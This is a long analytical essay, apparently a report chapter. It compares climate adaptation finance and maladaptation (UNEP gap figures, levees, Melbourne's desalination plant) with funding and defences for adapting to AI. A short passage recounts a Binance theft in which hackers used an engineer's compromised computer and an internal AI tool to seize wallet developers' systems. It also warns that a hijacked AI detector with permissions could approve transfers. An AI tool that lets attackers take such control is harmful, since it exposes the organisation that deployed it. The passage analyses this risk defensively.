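The previous edition gave different figures. In its chapter *Adaptation finance gap*, Watkiss, Butera and colleagues (2025) estimated needs using two methods and got a different answer from each.

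| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly needs by 2035 | $310 billion from models, $365 billion from countries' own plans | About $305 billion |
| Latest yearly finance | $26 billion (2023) | $28.2–31.7 billion (2024) |
| Needs divided by finance | 12 to 14 | About 10 to 11 |

Most of the apparent narrowing of the gap probably comes from changes in how UNEP calculates the figures. If finance rose by $1 billion to reach the 2024 range, the 2023 figure must have been between $27.2 billion and $30.7 billion, not the $26 billion given in the 2025 report. UNEP evidently revised the 2023 figure or counted it differently, which also casts doubt on the fall from $28 billion to $26 billion that the 2025 report described. The $5 billion drop in needs is even weaker evidence of a real change, because the 2025 report's two methods of estimating needs gave results $55 billion apart.

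Comparisons with older editions are even harder. According to Eco-Business' *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation*, UNEP used to estimate needs up to 2030 but moved to 2035 because governments had set a general climate finance goal for that year.

### How researchers arrive at the figures

The lower estimate of needs comes from models of the cost of protecting coasts, farms, roads and so on. It depends heavily on the level of protection chosen, because costs rise steeply with more protection, as they did in AD-DICE.

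The higher estimate starts from the plans that governments submit to the UN. Many plans include no costs, so researchers extrapolate from those that do. If countries with costed plans ask for $20 per person, a similar country of 10 million people without one would count as needing $200 million. The requests can be too high, because governments hoping for foreign money have a reason to ask for plenty, or too low, because a small ministry may overlook needs that a model would include. The two methods give estimates that differ by less than a fifth, which makes the rough size of the need believable even if the exact figure isn't.

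Figures for adaptation money received depend on how donors label and count projects. Donor governments report their aid to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and mark whether adaptation is each project's main objective, a significant one or not an objective. Suppose a road costs $100 million, including $10 million for larger drains to cope with heavier rain. A donor that counts the whole road reports $100 million of adaptation finance. The European Union counts 40% of a project's funding when adaptation is a significant but secondary objective, which gives $40 million. Development banks try to count only the part that deals with climate risk, which gives about $10 million.

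Loans raise a different problem, because the totals usually count them at full value even though the recipient has to repay them. Suppose a country borrows $100 million for twenty years at 1% interest, when it would otherwise have paid 5%. The lower rate is worth about as much to the country as a $50 million gift. A loan at 5% would save the country nothing, but the totals can count either loan as $100 million.

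In the climate convention, rich countries also promised "new and additional" money, but the convention didn't define the phrase. A donor could measure additional money against its aid budget in an earlier year or against the old target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid, or it could count any money it had not reported before. If a donor moves $500 million of aid from schools to flood banks, adaptation finance rises by that amount and total aid stays the same. Whether the recipient is better off depends on whether the flood banks do more good than the schools would have.

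The total looks larger because donors apply the adaptation label generously, count loans at full value and relabel existing aid. Developing countries therefore probably get less extra help than $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion, though nobody can say how much less without examining individual projects.

### Promises for 2025 and 2035

In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, governments urged developed countries to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, to about $40 billion. According to the 2025 gap report, summarised in Capacity4dev's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025), they would miss this target on current trends. A year later, UNEP thought they could still meet it because development banks had probably increased their financing significantly in 2025.

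Adaptation finance would have to rise by between 26% and 42% in a single year to get from the 2024 range to $40 billion. Development banks also mostly lend, so countries could meet the goal largely with money that recipients have to repay.

The Global Mutirão, a text from COP30 in Brazil in 2025, added a call to triple adaptation finance by 2035. UNEP puts the tripled amount at $85 billion to $120 billion a year. The lower figure is three times the low estimate for 2024, and the higher one is three times the $40 billion promised in Glasgow, so the range seems to reflect uncertainty about what countries agreed to triple.

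Even $120 billion would be only 39% of the $305 billion needed. UNEP's own estimate is lower, at 20% to 29% of needs, because it allows for inflation. Its percentages imply that inflation will reduce the money's value by a little more than a quarter by 2035.

The general climate finance goal doesn't fill the gap either. Under a 2024 decision, developed countries should "take the lead" in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in developing countries. That sum has to cover mitigation as well, and is slightly less than the estimated need for adaptation alone. UNEP considers it insufficient, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation*.

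At COP31, governments discussed a target of $120 billion for adaptation but left it undecided. A dollar figure would have ended the argument over the starting point, and this one was at the top of UNEP's range. The Turkish and Australian presidency had also proposed a "cover decision", an overall political statement, called the Antalya pact. The draft had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours of the longest COP in history, Carbon Brief reports.

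The call from Brazil to triple adaptation finance still stands, but it does not set any country's share. If the total falls short in 2035, each donor will be able to say that others should have paid more.

### Whose fault it is

Developing countries regard adaptation finance as an obligation under Article 4 of the climate convention, which contains no exception for tight budgets. Many complained at COP31 about the lack of progress on finance. Campaigners use stronger language, and Greenpeace's *Action needed as UNEP adaptation report exposes climate finance injustice* presents the funding gap as a matter of justice.

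Donors reply that the list of countries with obligations dates from 1992. China and the Gulf states count as developing under the convention, and the EU and other donors have argued for years that such countries should contribute. There is some support for this argument, since adaptation finance between developing countries rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024. If that money is additional to the main total, which allAfrica (2026) describes as funding from developed to developing countries, the two together were already close to $40 billion. But the Glasgow promise was about developed countries, so contributions from others don't fulfil it.

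Donor governments also need their parliaments to approve the money, and they increasingly want development banks and private investors to provide more. Their budgets are getting tighter. Grants from the UN's main climate funds jumped to about $920 million in 2024, but UNEP warned that this might not last because financial constraints were likely to grow after 2025. The 2024 figures predate the United States' heavy cuts to foreign aid in 2025.

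Both accounts can be right, since a parliament may find it hard to approve aid that its government owes. But the donors' argument about China would justify a larger total with more contributors, and it doesn't explain why their own contributions have stopped growing.

### Five explanations for the shortfall

Adaptation mainly benefits the place where it happens, while emission cuts slow warming everywhere. A self-interested donor would therefore pay for emission cuts abroad, such as a wind farm in Kenya, but would pay for adaptation only at home. Adaptation's small share of climate finance fits this, but rich countries sometimes neglect adaptation at home too, as when FEMA cancelled grants for it, seemingly because voters don't notice the floods that drainage projects prevent.

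Adaptation earns little revenue. A wind farm sells electricity, so a bank can lend to it and expect repayment, but a sea wall earns nothing from the people it protects. This explains why private investors put their money elsewhere, and why adaptation loans are a burden on governments, which have to repay them out of taxes. It doesn't explain why donors give so little, because grants need no financial return. Some of the best measures earn nothing. The World Health Organization says that six measures, including heatwave warnings and water supplies that withstand extreme weather, could save 1.6 million lives a year.

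The countries that most need adaptation money can do little to a donor that breaks its promise. At COP31, vulnerable states helped to stop a text they disliked, but this didn't bring them any money. Their weakness also shows in the wording of the promises, with governments "urging" a doubling of adaptation finance and "calling for" a tripling. Oil exporters had far more influence in earlier talks.

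**Stigma.** Adaptation's old reputation as a form of surrender delayed the first funds and left less time to build institutions, but it is a weak explanation for the present shortage. By 2015 nearly every government had endorsed adaptation in the Paris Agreement, and finance grew after 2019. If stigma had been the main obstacle, growth should have accelerated as the stigma faded. *Climate Adaptation Funding Falling Short, UNEP Warns* (Bonasia, 2026) reports that growth has slowed instead.

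**Limited capacity to spend.** A ministry with a handful of staff may struggle to design a project, apply to a fund and supervise the builders. UNEP says that institutional barriers slow adaptation and that finance alone won't be enough. But requests to the loss and damage fund already far exceed its pledges, so that fund isn't limited by a lack of applications. Donors could also pay for the missing staff. Although limited capacity would slow the results of a large funding increase, it gives donors little reason to offer only a small one.

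The best explanation for why donors give little to adaptation is that its benefits are local and its recipients are weak. Nobody else steps in because adaptation brings in too little revenue. Advocates worked for years to improve adaptation's reputation and succeeded, but this didn't change donors' incentives or raise revenue.

### Who pays for adaptation to AI

Much adaptation to AI has the same revenue problem. A bank that stops fraud saves its own money, so it buys security without help. A rural hospital or a small water company may face the same attackers with hardly any budget. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that he expects to direct significant resources to organisations that can't deploy new defences as quickly as large companies.

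Governments have begun to spend as well. The UK is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models rather than cash.

| Who provides it | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public money for the biosecurity laboratory |
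| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | Credits and model access for the same laboratory |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience programme | More than $130 million | Grants it was finalising in June 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, jobs programme | $250 million | Work on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI, the company | $1 billion | Subsidised access to cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships |

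On paper, the offers that consist mainly of access and services are worth more than twice the cash, but their value is as uncertain as that of a climate loan. If a company normally charges hospitals $1,000 a month for a security tool that costs it $200 a month per hospital to run, it can give the tool to 1,000 hospitals for a year and announce a $12 million gift that costs it $2.4 million. A hospital with a security team might gain more than the $12,000 it would normally pay, while one with nobody to act on the tool's warnings might gain nothing.

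OpenAI's $1 billion programme, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, includes training and technical support, which addresses part of that problem. Hospitals would still have to find money for permanent staff and for replacing old systems. OpenAI also benefits if essential services come to depend on its products. Aid agencies call this tied aid, meaning money that the recipient must spend on the donor's goods.

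### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The largest promise is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation committed to disease research and AI resilience in October 2025. The foundation didn't divide the sum between the two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted in December that the foundation also hadn't said how quickly it would make the grants.

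In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected the foundation to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes combined. By December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

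This is a substantial sum, and it came faster than Taylor had promised. But at $1 billion every eight months, the foundation would need almost 17 years to spend the pledged $25 billion, even if every grant counted towards it. The $130 million for resilience that Zaremba announced in June is about 0.5% of the pledge.

Some of that $130 million isn't strictly for adaptation. Zaremba's programme covers defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Research that makes a model more truthful, for instance, is closer to capability modification. The foundation also considers work on jobs part of resilience but treats it as a separate programme. Including it would bring the total to $380 million. A future "AI adaptation gap report" would need rules for how to count such cases, just as climate donors need a rule for roads with larger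 drains.

The OpenAI Foundation can clearly afford to give more. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It granted about $41 million in 2025. Don Howard, who heads another American foundation, called the initial grants "embarrassingly small" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

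That criticism was a little early. The foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. Nearly all its new wealth consists of shares or rights to shares, which it can't give to grantees such as hospitals, and it received them when OpenAI finished restructuring in October, two months before the year ended.

Wealth of this kind also ties the budget for protection to the success of one AI company. If OpenAI sells more AI and its shares rise, the foundation has more to spend just as society has more to adapt to. A scandal or a strict new law could lower the share price and leave the foundation with less. Because restrictions could cost the foundation money, its board has a conflict of interest in the choice between restriction and adaptation.

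### What poorer countries get

Very little of this money is for protecting people in poorer countries. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reports that the foundation's community grants for 2026 went to 163 nonprofits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C. OpenAI calls its cybersecurity programme global, but the programme will start with American operators and expand abroad later, according to *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026).

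Other projects do reach further. The foundation is working on AI forecasts for small farmers and on AI that people can use by voice. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership* describes the two foundations' offer of $50 million to cities anywhere in the world that want to improve public services with AI. These projects spread the benefits of AI. A city that runs its clinics with AI may serve patients better, but it will also need money to defend a new system that attackers can break into.

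Poorer countries have no counterpart to Article 4 of the climate convention to cite when they ask for help adapting to AI. But they may benefit from defences that others pay for. When an engineer in California fixes a flaw in widely used software, a hospital in Nepal can install the same update. Early detection of an engineered virus helps every country that gets the warning. Rich countries therefore have a much stronger selfish reason to pay for some AI defences abroad than for another country's sea wall. That reason doesn't extend to retraining workers in Dhaka or hiring someone to install the hospital's update.

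### A levy on developers

Adaptation to climate change has been short of money because it depends on donations and annual budgets, so a charge that governments collect automatically looks attractive. The Adaptation Fund had such a charge under the Kyoto Protocol. A project in a developing country, such as a wind farm, could earn credits for the emissions it avoided and sell them to buyers in rich countries. The fund received 2% of most of these credits and sold them.

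No parliament had to approve the money each year, but the income depended on the price of the credits, which fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. A project that earned a million credits gave the fund 20,000 of them, worth $400,000 at $20 each but only $10,000 at 50 cents. The fund came to rely on voluntary contributions from governments, which the levy had been meant to avoid. The market that replaced Kyoto's under the Paris Agreement sets aside a larger share of credits for the fund, 5%, but another fall in price would still reduce its income.

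The levy also took money from the wrong people. It charged projects that reduced emissions, while a coal plant outside the scheme paid nothing.

Proposals for AI would charge the companies that create the risk. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses their models, mainly to help people who lose their jobs. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford had proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to give away part of any future profits large enough to matter on the scale of the world economy.

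| | Adaptation Fund levy | Token tax | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Projects that cut emissions | Companies that sell the use of AI | Companies with enormous profits |
| When the money comes | When projects earn credits | As customers use AI | Only after profits pass the threshold |
| Main weakness | Income collapses with the price of credits | Misses models that people run on their own computers | Companies have to volunteer, and the harm may come first |

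The token tax looks best for adaptation because its income would rise as AI spreads. Each $10 billion of taxed revenue would yield $300 million, more than twice the resilience grants the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in June. The tax would not cover models with public weights, which a criminal can run without paying anyone. This gap would matter less for raising money than for controlling misuse, as long as most customers keep buying from large companies.

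A flat charge wouldn't make developers more careful. In the earlier example, a company stood to earn $40 million by releasing a dangerous model early. If all of that were revenue, a 3% tax would take $1.2 million, and the early release would still be profitable. Liability for the damage would deter the company, but it would pay only after a court had found it to blame, too late to fund a hospital's defences beforehand. A government that wants to deter dangerous releases and fund defences in advance needs both liability and a charge, or a levy that rises with the danger of the model, which would require a way to measure that danger.

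Poorer countries would also care about who spends the proceeds. Developing countries hold most of the seats on the Adaptation Fund's board, and the levy went to the fund under an international agreement. A token tax passed by the US Congress would go to the US Treasury, and a hospital in Nepal would receive some of it only if Congress voted to send it abroad.

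## When protective measures make things worse

More money for adaptation helps only if the projects it pays for protect people. Some projects achieve nothing, and others leave people in more danger than before, which climate researchers call maladaptation.

A sea wall has failed as an adaptation if a storm knocks it down and the town floods as badly as it would have without one. It is maladaptation if it stands but traps rainwater that used to drain into the sea, so that streets flood in storms that were once harmless. According to Schipper's *Maladaptation* (2020), sea walls in Fiji had this effect and also changed where the sea deposits sediment, which left people elsewhere on the coast more exposed. The distinction is less clear in a poor town, because spending its savings on a wall that fails leaves it less money to prepare for the next flood.

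### Melbourne's water crisis

Barnett and O'Neill (2010), in an earlier article also called *Maladaptation*, listed five ways in which adaptation can backfire and found all five in Melbourne. The city had received below-average rain every year since 1996. In 2007 the state premier announced a desalination plant at Wonthaggi, which could supply 150 billion litres a year, and a pipeline to bring another 75 billion from the north of the state.

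| Pathway to maladaptation | In Melbourne |
|---|---|
| It adds greenhouse gas emissions | Running the plant would emit over 900,000 tonnes a year |
| It burdens the most vulnerable | To recover at least A$4.25 billion, water charges would rise by about 11% a year from 2009 to 2013, which would hurt poorer households most |
| It costs more than the alternatives | Purified waste water could supply 42% more for 60% of the cost |
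| It weakens the incentive to adapt | Households had bought rainwater tanks and taken shorter showers, but could now leave the problem to the government |
| It limits later choices | Large works would commit the city's money and institutions to one course for decades |

Supporters of the plant called it carbon neutral because the state would add enough renewable energy to match its use. Barnett and O'Neill replied that the same wind farms could have reduced existing emissions instead. This objection holds only if someone would have built the wind farms without the plant.

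The usual example of adaptation that adds emissions is air conditioning on a grid powered by coal or gas. One city's air conditioners warm the planet by a tiny amount, so the people they cool are almost certainly better off. The harm comes from the combined emissions of billions of people cooling their homes this way.

Some of the pathways are more serious than others. Paying too much for water is wasteful, but it doesn't by itself make anyone more likely to run short. Barnett and O'Neill include high cost because they compare each project with its alternatives. They offer the five pathways as questions to ask before committing money.

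Later events fit their worry about large works. Heavy rain ended the drought before the plant was finished in 2012, and Melbourne then ordered no water from it for several years. But their other example turned out differently. Santa Barbara, California, built a $34 million desalination plant in 1990 and had never needed it by 2009. Barnett and O'Neill suspected that the city kept it mainly because it had already spent the money. In 2017, after years of drought, the city brought the plant back into service.

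### Whose vulnerability counts

Barnett and O'Neill define maladaptation as action against climate risk that harms or increases the vulnerability of "other systems, sectors or social groups". Read literally, this definition excludes harm to the people a measure was meant to protect, such as a wall that floods those living behind it. A 2016 definition by Juhola and colleagues, quoted in MACC Hub's *Maladaptation*, covers effects on both those people and outsiders. It also covers measures that indirectly make society more vulnerable by undermining sustainable development.

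Schipper puts the intended beneficiaries at the centre and distinguishes three uses of the word:

- **Rebounding vulnerability.** The people a project was meant to help end up more exposed. Farmers might sell their land for jobs in an industry that is just as sensitive to the climate, and have nothing to return to when it cuts those jobs.
- **Shifting vulnerability.** Someone else ends up more exposed, as when farmers upstream irrigate their fields and leave less water for those downstream.
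- **Other side effects.** In Peru, an adaptation project gave women small loans to start businesses, and domestic violence rose because men resented their success.

Schipper thinks the broader uses distract from projects that hurt their own beneficiaries, a harm she considers preventable. She is right that the Peruvian case, though terrible, is not about vulnerability to climate change. But the farmers downstream have lost water they need in a drought, and a government that ignored them would overstate how much protection the irrigation provided.

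Much of the evidence on who gets hurt comes from *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 34 studies of foreign-funded adaptation at the request of Norway's development minister. Some projects reinforced existing vulnerability. One in São Tomé and Príncipe offered help only to people with land and pushed small farmers into casual work for larger landowners. Other projects moved the risk, such as embankments that protected one community but increased flooding downstream. Others created new risks. Ethiopia settled herders as a climate resilience measure, and their food supply became less secure.

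Eriksen and colleagues blame four things: planners don't understand why people are vulnerable, those people have little say in the design, old development projects are relabelled as adaptation, and too little thought goes into what success would mean. The first two help explain a finding from Malawi, where the areas in greatest need received proportionately less money from 27 donors. The donors favoured places that were easy to reach and where they already had projects.

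The review doesn't show how often adaptation backfires, because its 34 studies are not a random sample. The researchers searched by keyword and began with projects they already knew. Outsiders can also see maladaptation where there is none. Barnett and O'Neill cite a warning that researchers often label herders' migration during droughts as maladaptive, although it is a long-established and sensible way to keep animals alive.

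Many measures help in some ways and harm in others. Reckien and colleagues (2023) therefore treat adaptation and maladaptation as two ends of a continuum. They judge a measure by six criteria, including its effects on ecosystems, emissions and people on low incomes.

### The levee effect

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. It can increase flood damage in four steps:

1. The levee stops the small floods that used to come every few years.
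2. The land behind it looks safe, so people build there.
3. Years pass without a flood, and residents forget the danger and stop preparing.
4. A rare flood breaks or overtops the levee and hits many more houses than before.

In a hypothetical flood plain with 100 houses, a small flood every ten years does $20,000 of damage to each house, and a large one every hundred years does $100,000. The average loss is $3,000 a year per house, or $300,000 in total. A levee that stops only the small floods reduces this to $1,000 per house, or $100,000 in total. Total losses then exceed their original level only if the number of houses more than triples. With 400 houses, for example, they reach $400,000 a year.

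This example doesn't depend on anyone being complacent. Each house is three times safer than it would have been, and a well-informed family could reasonably choose to live there. The extra building is a mistake only if buyers underestimate the large flood or expect taxpayers to cover their losses. If people forget the risk, the large flood does more harm, because they have no insurance and keep their valuables on the ground floor.

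Gilbert White, an American geographer, described the problem in the 1940s, when the US government relied on dams and levees to control floods. White and others showed that many of these works were inadequate and that some had increased vulnerability, according to the National Academies. He later led a University of Chicago team that studied building on flood plains. Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks* reports the team's finding that average yearly flood losses had kept rising almost as fast as before, despite $4 billion spent on protection over 21 years. That finding is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of levees, since the country was also becoming richer and more populous.

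*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of levees on house building by comparing construction before and after new levees with construction in places that had none. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%, and the effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time.

The levee in the example would still reduce total damage if it increased building by 50%. If 50 more houses would have gone up without it, 75 go up with it. The average yearly loss is $175,000 for 175 houses behind the levee, compared with $450,000 for 150 houses without one. With these numbers of houses, the levee would increase total damage only if it prevented less than a seventh of the loss per house. That could happen where rare, large floods do nearly all the damage, or where a breach is much more destructive than an ordinary flood.

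Researchers found such destructive breaches when they modelled the Sny levee system on the Mississippi. UC Davis reports that the system prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming. But for up to a third of the homes behind it, the risk of damage was higher with the levees than without them, because levee failures are so catastrophic. In the models, the levees also raised the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. These harms don't depend on anyone building new houses, so banning construction behind the levees would not remove them.

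### Evidence against a universal effect

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses records of thousands of American levees and about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more on the protected land than in the surrounding county, especially in the central and western United States, but in some counties it slowed. The national effect also seems to have reversed over time, which the researchers attribute to regulation. They measured urban growth, not flood risk, and acknowledge that a better definition of the levee effect would include risk.

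Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports a similar change on flood plains in general. Since at least 2000, flood plains have not received an outsize share of new housing, even though waterside homes sell for more and many American towns began beside rivers. This shows that governments and developers can avoid risky land, though it doesn't show what happened behind levees in particular.

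People don't always forget past disasters either. In a 2021 study of people living below a dam in Brisbane, Australia, Starominski-Uehara found that residents who had lived through earlier disasters did not feel safe and kept taking precautions.

In *When risk reduction backfires*, Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and of similar effects from measures such as insurance. They judged that 69.6% provided conclusive evidence that protection had backfired, and that 5.4% reported that the effect was absent or that something had reduced it. But researchers tend to study places where they suspect a problem, so 69.6% is not the probability that a new levee will backfire. Fusinato and colleagues point out that 42.9% of the studies looked only at how many people or buildings were exposed to the hazard. An increase in houses behind a levee doesn't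 prove that residents feel falsely safe or have stopped preparing.

Flood maps, like levees, can encourage building in risky places. US rules require flood insurance and stronger buildings in zones marked as high risk, so it is cheaper to build just outside them, and buyers may assume that unmarked land is safe even though floods can reach it too. ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes a study of more than 2,300 counties in which up to 24% of all development was within 250 metres of a mapped zone. Some of that development would be there anyway, because towns grow along rivers.

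### Lock-in and how to plan for it

Once people have built behind a levee, removing it becomes very expensive. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management*, a critical review, describes how flood defences often lead to lock-in, where past investment makes it costly to change course.

Suppose a town of 100 houses can move to higher ground for $30 million or build a wall for $20 million, and it builds the wall. Thirty years later, the sea has risen and the town has grown to 400 houses. Moving would now cost $120 million and raising the wall would cost $40 million, so the town raises the wall. It has chosen the cheaper option both times, but it has spent $60 million, twice what moving would have cost at the start, and four times as many houses now depend on the wall.

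This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep paying for something only because they have already paid so much. A city that maintains a useless plant for that reason could save money by closing it, whereas the town behind the wall really would have to pay more to leave. Lock-in can also occur without physical structures. Schipper describes how farmers with crop insurance concentrated on the cash crops it covered, grew fewer drought-resistant ones, and lost touch with neighbours they had once relied on in bad years, so they needed the insurance more than before.

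Planners can reduce lock-in by making decisions in stages. The town could build a low wall on foundations wide enough for a higher one, keep the land behind it free of new houses, and agree in advance how much sea-level rise would lead the town to raise the wall or start relocating. Wider foundations that cost $2 million now and would save $10 million when the wall needs raising are worth building if the chance of needing a higher wall is above one in five. Britain's Environment Agency took this approach to London's flood defences in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which links later choices to measured changes such as sea-level rise.

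A future council can abandon a staged plan. When the sea reaches the agreed level, homeowners may demand a higher wall instead of moving, and developers may have persuaded the council to let them build on the empty land. *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change* argues that planning should account for such vested interests, along with the values and institutions that make it hard to change course.

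### How defences against AI could backfire

Defences against AI are too new to have a track record like that of levees. Barnett and O'Neill's five pathways are still useful for deciding where to look for problems, and some digital security measures have already gone wrong in similar ways.

**Adding to the original problem.** The closest AI equivalent of an air conditioner's emissions is a defence that helps to fund the threat. A hospital might buy protection from a developer whose models also help attackers, and its fees would help to pay for a more capable model. This is conjecture, and one hospital's fees would make little difference to a developer with many other customers. Depending on a few suppliers is a more immediate danger. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The computers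 failed together because they shared a defence, although CrowdStrike had not created the threat it guarded against and nobody had attacked it. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about relying on the same few models therefore applies to defences too.

**Burdening the weakest.** Better defences at a bank may divert criminals to a rural hospital, as the Sny levee diverts water to Hannibal. Whether this happens depends on the attackers. A levee can't reduce the water in the river, but a criminal who finds banks too difficult might give up. Criminals who can attack thousands of targets cheaply with AI seem more likely to move on to the next one, though that too is conjecture. Tools that detect AI-written text have already burdened the wrong people. Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them in 2023, and on average the tools labelled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native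 speakers as AI-written, a mistake that leaves an accused student having to prove they didn't use AI.

A protective measure can make things worse by costing more than the alternatives. For example, a hospital could spend its whole security budget on an AI system that looks for intruders, when working backups would let it recover from many more kinds of attack.

**Weakening the incentive to take care.** Suppose a bank's clerks phone customers back before every large transfer and catch 90% of calls made with cloned voices (the figures here are invented). The bank buys a detector that catches 95%, and the clerks stop phoning. Successful frauds fall from 10% of attempts to 5%. Then criminals learn to fool the detector, which now catches 60%, so 40% of attempts succeed, four times the rate before the bank bought it. If the clerks had kept phoning, only 4% would succeed, assuming the two checks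 fail independently. The bank's mistake is to assume that any call that passes the detector is genuine, much as buyers assume that land outside a flood zone won't flood.

Detectors can be far worse than 95%. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its tool for recognising AI-written text because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, the tool identified 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The withdrawal limited the damage, but a school that had replaced oral exams with the detector would have had to bring them back.

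**Limiting later choices.** As AI makes fake people easier to create, more websites may ask users to prove who they are. The documents they collect then become a target for hackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer-service contractor's system and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the company had used in appeals about age checks. Those checks were meant to protect children, but checks against AI impostors would create the same kind of document store.

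A larger identity system could also be used for surveillance. A government might introduce it to keep bots out of public consultations, and a later government might use it to find out who criticised a minister. By then banks and employers could depend on it, which would make it hard to abolish. This is also conjecture, but staged planning suggests some precautions. A law could require websites to delete documents after checking them, and it could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it.

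### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, with the help of one of its own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the sum is in Singapore dollars) gives the exchange's account. In June an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold the currency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallet team. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a fake interview and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they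 spent nearly four hours moving the money.

The case shows a risk from adopting AI rather than a failed defence, because nothing in Binance's account suggests that the AI tool was there to protect the exchange. A cybersecurity expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* likewise treats the theft as a warning about the security of AI in the workplace. Other parts of the attack, such as the fake job interviews, used well-known techniques.

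Binance plans to strengthen its defences by investing more in AI that detects attacks. A detector only has to read records to raise an alarm. If Binance also lets it change permissions or approve transfers, anyone who hijacks it could do the same.

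## Measuring whether a society has adapted

Somebody has to measure the results of a levee or a fraud detector to learn whether it protects people. Mitigation has a convenient unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Governments have been trying for years to agree on measures of adaptation, and they still lack methods for some of the measures they have chosen.

### Why adaptation has no tonne

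A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. Scientists convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents by comparing how much each warms the planet over a century. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a farm that cuts 10 tonnes of methane has cut the equivalent of about 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane would count as about 80 tonnes, because methane breaks down quickly. Once governments agree to use a century, they can add cuts from a farm in Brazil to cuts from a power station in Poland and compare the total with a target.

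Successful adaptation prevents harm, and nobody can directly count harm that didn't happen. Suppose a flood in 2010 hits 50,000 people and kills 50. The town installs sirens, and a flood in 2030 hits 100,000 people and kills 60. Deaths have risen, but at the 2010 rate 100 people would have died, so the town can claim that the sirens saved 40 lives. This is true only if the floods were equally severe and nothing else changed. If many families had moved from huts into concrete houses, the houses may have saved those lives instead. If warming made the second flood deeper, the sirens may have saved more than 40 people.

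Results from different places are also hard to add together. One project keeps cattle alive in a drought, and another keeps salt water out of a temple. An economist can put a dollar value on both, but then protecting one expensive villa may count for more than protecting twenty huts. People also want different things. The islanders of Boigu want to stay, so relocation would be a failure for them, though another village might consider it a success.

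Young Lives' *Implementing the Global Goal on Adaptation for child-responsive climate action at COP31* (2026) quotes governments' decision that adaptation is "context-specific" and that countries may break down their figures by age, gender, disability and other characteristics. Without such a breakdown, an improvement in a country's average access to clean water could hide the fact that children in one district are getting sicker.

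### Four ways to judge a flood warning

Evaluators distinguish between measures of input, process, output and outcome. A town with a new flood-warning system could report any of them:

| Kind of measure | What the town reports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | It spent $2 million on flood warnings | It bought the wrong equipment |
| Process | It has a warning plan and a committee that meets every month | Nobody carries out the plan |
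| Output | It has 40 working sirens, and 90% of residents can hear one | People hear the sirens and stay at home |
| Outcome | Fewer people die than in an equally severe flood without sirens | Something other than the sirens saved them |

Residents care most about the outcome, but the town can't measure it until it floods, which might take decades. In the meantime, the town could hold a drill and count how many people reach high ground within half an hour. A drill tests more of the steps between sounding the siren and saving lives, though it still doesn't measure the outcome.

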